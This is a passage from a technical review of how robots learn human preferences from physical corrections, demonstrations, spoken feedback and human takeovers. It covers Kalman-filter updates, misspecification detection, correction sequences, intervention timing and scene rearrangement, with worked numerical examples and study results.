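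*Masked IRL* (2025) uses words in a similar way for demonstrations. A language model marks which parts of the robot's situation an instruction concerns, and training penalizes the learned reward for depending on any other part. This worked as well as or better than giving the reward model the instruction as an extra input. A model that only gets the extra input can still pick up on coincidences, such as an object that was nearby in every demonstration. The same penalty could be useful for pushes, which often change irrelevant things, but the experiments covered only demonstrations.

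If the person says nothing, the robot can ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, developed a robot that detects which features its demonstrations have not covered well enough, explains in ordinary language what it is unsure about, and requests a demonstration to address it. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, the robot learned the reward significantly better this way than by asking at random or just collecting more data. If a push both lowered and tilted a cup, a robot could likewise ask whether the person meant to tilt it, although frequent questions would make correcting the robot with a quick push less convenient.

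## How sure the robot should be after a correction

Even if the robot interprets a push sensibly, the push can leave some of the person's preferences unclear. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) describes a robot that carries coffee past a laptop with a table nearby. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the table. A robot that keeps only its best estimate of the weights learns to avoid both, although the person may be happy for it to cross the table. If the robot also tracked its uncertainty about each weight, it could try to learn the person's preference about the table, or avoid the table when nobody is there to correct the robot.

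### A Kalman filter for corrections

A Kalman filter estimates something hidden from a series of noisy measurements, such as an aircraft's position from radar readings. Losey and O'Malley treat the person's weights as the hidden quantity and each correction as a measurement. The robot keeps an estimate θ of the weights and a covariance matrix P. The diagonal entries of P are the variances of the weights, and the other entries describe how errors in different weights go together. After each correction, the robot does the following:

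1. It adds a small covariance M to P, because the person's preferences may drift between corrections.
2. It calculates H, the rate at which the features of its planned trajectory would change with each weight.
3. It calculates the gain K = (P + M)Hᵀ[H(P + M)Hᵀ + N]⁻¹, where N is the covariance of the person's random errors.
4. It changes the weights: new θ = old θ + K[Φ(ξ_C) − Φ(ξ_R)].
5. It reduces its uncertainty: new P = (I − KH)(P + M), where I is the identity matrix.

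Step 4 is the preference perceptron with the gain K in place of the step size. K is large for weights that are uncertain and clearly affect the path, and small if the person's corrections are imprecise.

For the cup, we can again fix the weight on h² at −1 and learn only the weight on height. The planned height is half this weight, so H is 0.5. Suppose the weight starts at 1.6 with a variance of 1, N is 0.25 and there is no drift. The gain is then 1. The push from 0.8 to 0.6 m lowers the weight to 1.4, so the robot plans to carry the cup at 0.7 m. The variance falls to 0.5, and the gain falls to 0.67 for the second push and 0.5 for the third, so the robot changes its weights less as it becomes more certain.

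### Choosing scenes and planning cautiously

The new covariance depends on the scene but not on what the person does in it. The robot can therefore calculate beforehand how much uncertainty a correction in each scene would remove, and choose the scene where it would learn most. With the numbers above, a correction halves the variance if H is 0.5 but reduces it by only 4% if H is 0.1.

In Losey and O'Malley's examples, a laptop far from the planned path was useless for learning, because small corrections didn't change the laptop feature. The robot chose to start between the laptop and the table when it was equally unsure about both, and closer to the table when it was less sure about the table. A real robot may only be able to choose its starting position, but in a virtual scene it can move the objects too.

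Once the corrections stop, the robot can use its remaining uncertainty to plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate of the weights and other sets of weights one standard deviation away, then looks for the trajectory with the best worst-case reward. Suppose one route crosses the table and has a length of 3, while another goes around it and has a length of 4. Each unit of length lowers the reward by 1. The first route has a table feature of 2, and the robot estimates the weight on this feature as 0, with a standard deviation of 1. By its best estimate, the rewards are −3 and −4, so it would cross the table. But if the weight is −1, crossing earns −5 while going around still earns −4, so a cautious robot goes around.

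Searching for such a trajectory is difficult for an arm with many joints, so Losey and O'Malley use a shortcut. They find the best reward the robot could achieve under each set of weights, choose the set for which that reward is lowest, and plan as though those weights were correct. In the example, the shortcut also sends the robot around the table.

A robot that is cautious in this way generally chooses less of any feature it is uncertain about. That makes sense for crossing a table but not for the height of a cup. If the possible heights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 m, the robot chooses 0.2 m. If the designers had measured height downward from the ceiling, it would choose 0.6 m. This happens because the weighted sum leaves out the constant −w², which doesn't affect how paths compare under one set of weights but does affect how rewards compare under different sets.

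### What the filter assumes about the person

Losey and O'Malley call a correction a "noisy improvement", but their filter relies on the stronger assumption that the features of the corrected trajectory equal those of the person's best trajectory plus random errors that average zero. They acknowledge that this is analogous to a noisily optimal demonstration.

In the cup example, the filter averages the heights where the pushes end, along with the robot's initial guess of 0.8 m. The person wants the cup at 0.3 m, and each push covers 40% of the remaining distance. After five pushes, the robot is still at 0.57 m, compared with 0.34 m for the preference perceptron. The filter's one-standard-deviation range is about 0.36 to 0.77 m, so a cautious planner would exclude the height the person wants.

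The drift term M can make the filter behave more like the perceptron. In this example, a drift variance of 0.5 makes the gain settle at 1 instead of shrinking toward zero, so later pushes keep moving the estimate by a fixed proportion.

Losey and O'Malley tested the filter with simulated people whose corrections violated its assumption. In each of 48 scenes, which varied in starting position and in where the laptop and table were, the person corrected only the point on the path with the largest error, moving it toward the matching point on her preferred path. These corrections were improvements with a consistent bias. The filter still learned faster than the preference perceptron and had less regret. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already had little uncertainty about one weight but was unsure of the other.

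In the results, the filter can tolerate corrections that change only part of the path. But the simulated person always wanted more of one feature and less of the other, so even a partial correction usually points the right way. A preference for a middle value, such as a certain cup height, is harder to learn. Cautious planning relies on the true weights falling within the robot's range of uncertainty, but the experiments measured the accuracy of the estimates instead.

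*BEE* (2026) bases its uncertainty on how much people's corrections vary. It learns a bell curve for how a person would correct each action proposed by a large pretrained robot model. Like SiLRI, it gives the robot more freedom where the corrections vary. The Kalman filter, by contrast, reduces its uncertainty by the same amount whether a push confirms or contradicts its estimate. But a narrow curve in BEE can be centered on the wrong action if people always stop short in the same way.

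### When no weights fit

A robot can also be wrong about which features matter. Suppose it has a feature for the cup's height but none for its tilt. The person turns the cup upright and accidentally lowers it by 5 cm. On the demonstration reading, the robot learns that the new height is best. On the other two readings, it learns that the cup should be lower. All three readings lead to a false conclusion, and tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot only considers different weights on height. No setting of those weights can express what the person wants, a problem called misspecification.

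Robots that don't learn weights have the same problem. In the one-sentence corrections that Kwon and colleagues studied, a person can't name a different object, so if the robot picked the wrong one, no number of these corrections would lead it to the right behavior.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the robot estimate how well any of its weights can explain what the person did. The robot does this by inferring β, a coefficient in the noisy-rational model that designers usually fix in advance. It infers a high β if some set of weights makes the person's behavior look nearly optimal, and a low β if the behavior looks random under every set. When β is zero, all weights explain the behavior equally well, so the robot learns nothing from it.

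For demonstrations, the robot can calculate a probability for each combination of weights and β. This is too slow during a push, so the robot instead checks how efficient the push was. It calculates the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount as the actual push u, and estimates

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of components in the push and λ is the penalty weight on effort. Suppose the only feature is height and the person pushes down with a force of 3 and sideways with a force of 1. Only the downward part was needed to change the height, so the difference in the denominator is (3² + 1²) − 3² = 1. With k = 2 and λ = 1, β is 1. If the sideways force is 4, the difference is 16 and β falls to about 0.06, because that much sideways effort suggests the person was trying to change something other than height.

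From earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot has learned which values of β are typical when it has the relevant feature and which are typical when it doesn't. It uses this to calculate a probability p that its features explain the new push, and updates its weights as follows:

new θ = old θ + η·p·[Φ(ξ_C) − Φ(ξ_R)]

If p is 1, this is the preference perceptron, and if p is 0, the robot ignores the push. With a step size of 2, accidentally lowering the cup by 5 cm would normally lower the planned height by 5 cm, but only by 0.5 cm if p is 0.1. In practice, the robot estimates β separately for each feature, because people often change several by accident.

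### Tests of the confidence estimate

To check the estimate, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct a robot arm once for each of several features, such as the cup's angle or its distance from the person. They then calculated β for a robot that had the relevant feature and for one that lacked it. β was significantly higher when the robot had the feature. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would often have learned something false.

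In a second study, another 12 people corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In the half of the tasks where the robot lacked the feature they were correcting, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than the usual update, and the weights changed less. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a push its features can't account for still hasn't learned to do what the person wanted.

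The method can also miss a misspecification. When 12 people demonstrated how to keep a cup away from their bodies, some of their paths also avoided a laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so it inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The more features a robot has, the more likely it is that one of them will fit the demonstrations by coincidence. Bobu and colleagues therefore think the robot needs many varied examples to detect a missing feature. The cutting-plane method for safety limits can fail in a similar way.

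The robot can also make the opposite mistake and doubt a push that it could have explained. In another test, people lowered the cup gradually toward the table. The robot's feature added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so lowering the cup immediately would have scored better. Although the robot had the right feature, individual demonstrations looked poor, and it needed all 12 to identify the preference clearly. A low β can therefore mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the robot's model of the person's choices is wrong, and the method can't distinguish between these causes.

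### The cost of ignoring imprecise pushes

Mehta and colleagues also tested Bobu and colleagues' method in their user study of StROL. People spent significantly longer correcting the robot with this method than with StROL, and the robot's regret was higher. Mehta and colleagues explain that a robot that ignores pushes it cannot account for may learn nothing from someone whose corrections are very imprecise.

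Instead of filtering out imprecise pushes, StROL adjusts the update so that more of them bring the weights closer to the true ones. If g is the change in the weights and e is the error in the current weights, this happens when

‖g‖² < 2e·g

With a single weight, an update reduces the error only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the error. When the robot carries the cup at 0.4 m and the person wants 0.3 m, the error in the weight on height is 0.2, so any decrease of less than 0.4 helps. With the preference perceptron and a step size of 2, a push that overshoots to 0.1 m lowers the weight by 0.6, so the error grows.

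How much StROL helps can also depend on how people correct the robot. In a driving simulation with 250 simulated drivers, StROL estimated preferences more accurately than the other methods when the drivers behaved much as they had in training. When their behavior was noisier and more biased, StROL was no longer significantly better than the ordinary update. In a simulation of a robot arm, it kept its advantage as the corrections became noisier and more biased. If the term StROL adds to the update is too strong, that term can pull the weights toward the preferences the designers expected and prevent a user with unusual preferences from teaching them to the robot. StROL also keeps only one estimate of the weights, so the robot doesn't track how uncertain that estimate is.

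### Learning the missing feature

Low confidence can also prompt the robot to ask for help. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the robot request "feature traces" when β falls below a threshold. To teach it about distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from several heights.

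The robot assumes that the missing feature decreases along each trace. A neural network φ learns the feature by comparing pairs of positions, with

P(position s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

A trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, provides 741 such comparisons. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. After training, it adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then learns the weight from the push it couldn't explain earlier.

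In tests with a real arm, an expert's traces produced more accurate rewards than a neural network learned from the same number of demonstrations. The robot has to learn both which features matter and how much each one counts from a demonstration, but only one feature from a trace.

Twelve people then taught features in a simulator, because the pandemic prevented a study with the real arm. Their features were not significantly less accurate than those of experts using the same simulator. Combined with expert corrections, these features led to better rewards than expert demonstrations on the real arm. But the researchers told participants which features to teach, and all twelve had technical backgrounds. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants the robot's motion to feel comfortable may not know how to show this with traces. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning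 by Learning Features* (2022), extends the approach to robots that learn before deployment. People teach each feature separately, then teach the combined reward.

Words can supply a missing feature more quickly. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model edits the robot's list of features after each spoken or typed correction. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. The robot then learns the features' weights from demonstrations.

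In seven simulated scenarios, this method, FLEX, scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is the best possible reward. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In a study with 12 people, participants thought FLEX understood their intentions significantly better than either of two other methods. They watched the robot in simulation, and the researchers later combined the participants' corrections with expert demonstrations on a real arm.

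FLEX replaces the confidence estimate with a yes-or-no answer from the language model about whether the existing features cover the correction. The model relies on common sense, so it can be wrong when someone has an unusual preference. For example, a person who is worried about a laptop may not mind if coffee passes over an old calculator. FLEX also uses the person's words only to choose features, so it ignores "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop".

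### Asking about features the robot already has

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but too little evidence about its weight. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β in their model of demonstrations. If the person paid no attention to a feature, its β is close to zero, and every possible weight explains her behavior equally well. The robot finds such features by checking how much each one varies between demonstrations. Someone who cares about keeping a cup upright will do so nearly every time, but the cup's distance from a laptop may vary widely if she isn't paying attention to it. The robot compares this variation with simulations in which the feature did or didn't matter.

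Wide variation could also mean that the person doesn't care, so the robot has to ask. In the study with a real robot arm, 12 people gave more demonstrations after the robot explained what it was unsure about, after watching the robot perform the task, or without any guidance. On a scale from 0 to 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 with the explanation and got worse by 0.016 and 0.018 in the other two conditions. These differences were statistically significant but small. The explanation also always identified the right feature, which a robot's own estimate might not do.

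*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same method to detect uncertain features, but the robot then generates its own questions about people's preferences instead of asking for more demonstrations. It concentrates on the features it is least certain about. This is similar to choosing scenes with the Kalman filter, except that the person answers questions rather than correcting a motion.

### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

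Even with the right features, a robot can become confident in the wrong weights because it misjudges what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper one. If a robot assumes she saw both, it concludes that she likes flashy packaging.

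If the person does something that isn't on the robot's list of the person's options, the robot can tell that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues studied cases where the robot can't tell. They simulated demonstrations on grids with patches of lava and gave the robot and the person different lists of options. The table shows how much regret the mismatch added compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mismatch reduced regret. "Best option" means the best one on either list.

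| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Usual effect on confidence | Mean added regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | Too confident | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | Too confident | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | Not confident enough | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

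The median added regret was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes did not change how well the robot behaved. A few very bad cases caused the high average in the last row. In the worst ones, the person chose the best option she had, but it was the worst on the robot's list, and the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

This could easily happen with a push. Suppose the arm is so stiff that the person can only leave the cup at 0.8 m or lower it to 0.6 m. She wants it at 0.3 m, so she lowers it to 0.6 m. The robot wrongly assumes that her options were 0.6, 0.45 and 0.3 m, leaving out 0.8 m. If β is 10 and the robot initially considers 0.3 and 0.8 m equally plausible, it now considers 0.8 m, the height she just pushed the cup away from, more than three times as likely as 0.3 m.

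Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume a larger set of options when in doubt, because this makes the worst errors less likely. This helps here, but not enough, because a robot that adds 0.8 m to its list still considers 0.8 m almost twice as likely as 0.3 m. If it assumes that she could choose only between 0.8 and 0.6 m, it considers 0.3 m about twice as likely as 0.8 m. Their advice is based mainly on cases where the person could have chosen the best option, and someone correcting a stiff arm often can't. They tested only demonstrations and left other kinds of feedback for later work. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines more generally the exact conditions under which a method for inferring rewards can tolerate a wrong model of human behavior.

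## What order, timing and changes to the scene add to a single push

Most of the update rules described so far treat each push as separate evidence, which can also lead a robot to misinterpret a push. People often correct a robot in several steps, and one step may help little, or even do some harm, until a later step completes the correction.

In an example from *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, by Mengxi Li, Alper Canberk, Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh, two robot arms are carrying a full bag of groceries toward a wet part of a table. A person wants them to put the bag on the dry side without squeezing or stretching it. She can push only one arm at a time, so redirecting the first arm deforms the bag. She then pushes the second arm the same way, and the bag recovers its shape.

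A robot that learns from the first push alone infers that the person pushing it doesn't mind a misshapen bag. With the preference perceptron, the second push may reverse the resulting change to its weights, but by then the robot has already replanned its motion with the wrong ones.

### Judging pushes as a sequence

Li and colleagues give the whole series of pushes a single score. For K pushes, the score is

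D = [sum of ρ^(K−i)·R(ξᵢ) over all pushes i] − λ·[sum of ‖uᵢ‖² over all pushes i]

Here ξᵢ is the planned path after push i, and uᵢ is the force of that push. Both the intermediate paths and the final one count, because a person is unlikely to crush her groceries just to avoid another push. The constant ρ (rho) makes earlier paths count less, and λ sets the penalty for effort.

The robot then compares D with D*, the highest score that a person with the same weights could have reached in K pushes:

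P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D − D*)

An invented example shows how this can reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose the person's penalty is 4 for a path that sends the left arm toward the wrong side and 1 for the effort of each push. The robot considers two possible values for her penalty on a stretched bag, 5 and 0. She redirects the left arm, which stretches the bag, and then the right arm, which removes the stretch. For simplicity, ρ is 1 and each push either redirects an arm completely or does nothing.

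If the robot judges each push separately, it compares the push with the best choice available at that moment:

- If she minds stretching, the first push scores −6 and doing nothing scores −4, so the push falls short by 2. The second push is the best choice.
- If she doesn't mind, the first push is the best choice. The second scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0, so it falls short by 1.

The robot therefore considers it 2.7 times as likely that she doesn't mind. If it judges the two pushes together, it reaches the opposite conclusion:

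- If she minds stretching, the sequence scores −5 + 0 − 2 = −7. Doing nothing twice scores −8, and no other sequence does better than −7.
- If she doesn't mind, the sequence scores −2. She could have scored −1 by leaving out the second push.

The robot now considers it 2.7 times as likely that she does mind, because the second push would have been wasted effort if she didn't care about the bag.

Finding D* is slow because the best sequence depends on when the person pushes as well as how. The robot does this search before the task for each candidate set of weights, so it only has to calculate D during the task.

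### Tests with linked pushes

Li and colleagues compared this method with two others. One learned from each push separately. The other compared the final path with the original one, so it could learn only after all the corrections were finished.

In a remote study, 15 people corrected simulated robots using the arrow keys in a web browser. With one robot, learning from the final path worked about as well as learning from the sequence of corrections. With two robots that had to stay in formation, learning from the final path became much less accurate, because even the best possible corrections left stretches of the path where the formation was wrong.

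Nine other people then corrected two real robot arms carrying a grocery bag, five times each. The robot had to identify the right weights from three candidates. It succeeded in 82% of cases using the sequence, 53% using the final path and 31% using each push separately. Treating pushes separately was therefore no better than guessing, which would have succeeded a third of the time. In some runs, the robot using that method favored the correct weights at first but moved away from them after more corrections.

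The gap is large, but the researchers chose a task in which fixing one problem causes another. They also told participants what to want and gave the robot only three possibilities. The comparison measured how well each method identified the weights, so it doesn't show whether people would need fewer pushes.

### What the moment of a takeover can reveal

*Learning from Interventions*, by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, trains a robot on both a person's takeovers and the time she leaves it alone. It assumes that she doesn't intervene while the robot's behavior is good enough, and takes over as soon as it isn't. The robot learns a cost for each action in each situation. The cost should be below a threshold while she leaves the robot alone and above it just before she takes over. During the takeover, her action should have a lower cost than any alternative. In tests with a real and a simulated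 car, the robot learned to avoid collisions from about a minute of human control.

The assumption roughly fits the finding by Teegavarapu and colleagues that people take over when progress stalls. But a person may also put up with poor behavior because intervening is tiring, or because she expects the robot to recover. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include both possibilities:

P(takeover) = F(value of her own action − value she expects from the robot's action − c)

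F is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% for zero. The constant c represents the effort of intervening. If c is 0.5 and her action is better by 1 than what she expects from the robot, the probability that she takes over is 69%. If she trusts the robot more and expects a difference of only 0.2, the probability falls to 38%, even if the robot is about to make the same mistake.

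MILE trains one network to model the person's policy and another to model what she expects the robot to do. In four simulated tasks, it matched or outperformed the other methods after 15 episodes. But the simulated people used MILE's own formula to decide when to intervene, which gave it an advantage.

The timing of real people's corrections does depend on the robot. Wang and colleagues compared a competent robot with a weak one. When the robot's motion made its goal obvious, people stepped in with 16% of the path left for the competent robot and 4% for the weak one. A late correction may mean that the mistake appeared late, or that the person had held off in case the robot was going to get it right.

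### Inferring a goal before the correction is over

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used data from the same shape-sorting experiment to test whether the timing of corrections helps a robot work out where a person wants an object to go. They used 3,585 corrections from 120 people, while the 2025 paper reported about 1,950 corrections from 60.

The method combines two sources of evidence about each possible goal:

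1. **When the person stepped in.** A neural network looks at seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it is heading straight for the goal. It predicts how likely a person with that goal would be to step in at each moment.
2. **Where the correction began.** A second network uses the position where the person grasped the gripper, and the direction and speed of her first movement, to predict where she will let go. The robot then calculates how likely that release point is for each goal.

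The robot raises the probability based on timing to the power 0.8 and the one based on position to the power 0.2, then multiplies them, so timing has more influence. The candidate goals were points 1 cm apart in a 40 by 60 cm area. To find out which positions were good enough, the researchers simulated 100,000 block drops for each shape, using simulators they had checked against real drops.

For corrections in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the planned motion, the combination identified the goal significantly better than either source alone. With corrections from the last 10% included, the combination did worse than position alone. By then, people usually grasped the gripper close to the goal, so its position already gave the robot most of the information it needed.

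Timing also didn't help once the person had let go, because she usually released the gripper very near the hole. Timing therefore helps only at the start of fairly early corrections, when a robot could use it to begin helping before the person has finished. Only about a quarter of the corrections in this dataset (876) came that early, within the first 90% of the planned motion.

The features also give some idea of what prompts people to step in. The network predicted corrections better from all seven features than from path efficiency alone, which earlier models usually use to represent the decision. Its predictions improved when the researchers removed distance to the goal from the features. Wang and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to whether the robot is moving as they expect than to how far it still has to go.

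### Comparisons from before and after a takeover

Wang and Fitzgerald turned those 876 corrections into comparisons. For the motion after the takeover, they used the two comparisons described earlier, between the corrected motion and the rest of the robot's plan, either on average or step by step. For the motion before it, they tested two assumptions about how the robot's behavior changed:

- It got steadily worse, so each moment was better than the next.
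- It improved up to some point and then got worse. The robot has to estimate when this peak occurred while it learns.

For each possible goal, the robot measures features such as progress and direction relative to that goal, then checks how well its learned values agree with the comparisons. The goal with the best agreement is the most likely one.

The table shows the error in the robot's belief about the goal, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that belief and a target distribution centered on the true goal with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A perfect match would score zero, and a robot that considered every point in the area equally likely would score about 2.8.

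| What the robot compared | Linear model | Nonlinear model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned motion, on average | 1.704 | 0.703 |
| Corrected and planned motion, step by step | 1.574 | 0.073 |
| Steady decline, neighboring moments | 2.095 | 0.159 |
| Steady decline, all pairs of moments | 2.043 | 0.216 |
| Rise then decline, neighboring moments | 2.570 | 0.239 |
| Rise then decline, all pairs of moments | 2.884 | 0.500 |

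The linear model, like the rewards in most of this research, is a weighted sum of features. It did little better than guessing when it used only what happened before the takeover. The nonlinear model, a small neural network, located the goal fairly accurately even with only the comparisons from before the takeover.

Wang and Fitzgerald then added timing by combining the step-by-step comparison with the assumption of steady decline. The combination had the lowest average error, but the robot did not infer the goal significantly better than with the step-by-step comparison alone.

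Timing was more useful for predicting when a person would step in. Assuming a steady decline gave an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the step-by-step comparison. In the final tests, the combined model predicted takeovers significantly better than the step-by-step comparison, and about as well as steady decline alone. Its predictions got worse when the researchers shuffled the order of the values before a takeover, so it was using how the values changed over time. The model also worked about as well for people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training.

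These results have two limitations. The researchers used the true goals as well as the comparisons to train the models, and nobody has yet trained a robot to act on the learned values. Wang and Fitzgerald only tested whether the values could identify goals and predict takeovers in recorded data.

The assumption of steady decline also doesn't fit every mistake. If a robot carries a cup at a constant but wrong height of 0.8 m, comparing earlier moments with later ones would teach it nothing about height. It might instead attribute the push to something that did change beforehand, such as the cup's distance from a laptop.

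### Training robots on the timing of takeovers

Simpler uses of timing have already improved how robots behave. In *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm learns small adjustments to a policy it has copied from 20 demonstrations. It gets a reward of 10 for success and penalties of 0.018, 0.03 and then 0.05 for the last three steps before a takeover, which together last less than half a second.

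With the penalties, the robot learned an easy peg insertion task in eight minutes and succeeded every time. Without them, its success rate was only 92% after 30 minutes, and it still needed frequent help. With the penalties but no training to imitate people's actions, it succeeded only 20% of the time. On this task, the timing of takeovers was useful when combined with what people did during them, but worked poorly on its own.

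Penalizing the last half second makes sense only if people react promptly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, point out that a supervisor may be distracted or may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Like the safety driver's last-moment braking, a late takeover shows the robot a rescue but not how to avoid needing one. In tests with a simulated humanoid, HG-DAgger averaged a reward of 4,165 when trained on prompt takeovers and 3,343 when trained on the same amount of data with long delays.

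Their remedy is to have the supervisor rate how late each takeover was. A rating of 1 means the robot had made only a minor mistake, and 4 means she was too late to prevent a crash. The robot then compares short stretches of driving. A stretch that led to a takeover should score worse than one that didn't, as long as the supervisor was at least as tolerant during it as during the other. From many such comparisons, the robot learns which actions in a stretch probably caused the takeover.

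In a simulated highway test with human supervisors, 34% of drives with this method ended early because of a crash or a similar failure, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger and 100% for the method of Spencer and colleagues, which wrongly treated many of the moments before a late takeover as good. The advantage was smaller at a roundabout (24%, against 36% and 30%) and at an intersection (40%, against 45% and 44%). With rough ratings, the method's failure rate on the highway rose to 58%. The supervisors intervened more than 2,200 times in that test, so rating every takeover adds considerable work.

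### Correcting the scene instead of the robot

A person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop also changes much else about its motion. Ngui and colleagues propose that the robot instead replay the same motion while the person rearranges the scene, for example by moving the laptop, until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, its speed, posture and path length can't explain why it became acceptable, so the explanation must involve the object the person moved.

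A change to the scene can also express preferences that a push can't. Someone who wants a cup on the table kept away from a laptop can't show this by pushing the robot's arm, because the distance between the two objects stays the same. She could move one of the objects instead. In a virtual scene, she could also swap a full cup for an empty one to show that the contents matter.

The method, FERRET, extends the feature traces of *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, in which a person moves the arm away from the laptop. With FERRET, the person can instead move the laptop away from the arm's path, and the robot learns the new feature in the same way from either kind of trace.

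Ngui and colleagues tested two kinds of network. The relational model describes each object by its type, properties and position relative to the robot's gripper. Moving a laptop 10 cm to the left therefore changes this description in the same way as moving the gripper 10 cm to the right, so the network can learn from either. The graph model learns the relevant relations itself and can also represent how objects relate to one another.

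They compared these networks with the original method in three simulated scenarios:

- **A laptop to avoid.** All the networks eventually learned this from traces of the robot's arm. When the traces moved the laptop instead, only the relational model learned the right area. The graph models avoided too large an area, and the original method lacked the information it needed about the scene.
- **A laptop next to a harmless cup.** From traces of the arm, no network could tell that only the laptop mattered. From traces that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned to avoid the laptop and ignore the cup.
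- **A laptop to avoid only when carrying an open cup.** The graph models handled this best. The original method treated open and closed cups alike because it had no information about objects' properties.

The second scenario is the clearest evidence for changing the scene, because the change resolved an ambiguity that more traces of the arm did not. The third shows the value of describing objects' properties, but it used only traces of the arm and so did not test scene changes.

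Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and knew which feature each one should teach. An ordinary user might move the laptop and the cup together, or put the laptop somewhere that creates a new problem. Even a careful change can have more than one explanation, because moving the laptop away from the robot's path may also move it away from the cup. Some preferences also have nothing to do with the scene, so a person who likes the cup carried at 0.3 m has no object to move and still has to push the arm or say "lower". Ngui and colleagues plan a user study of how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene.
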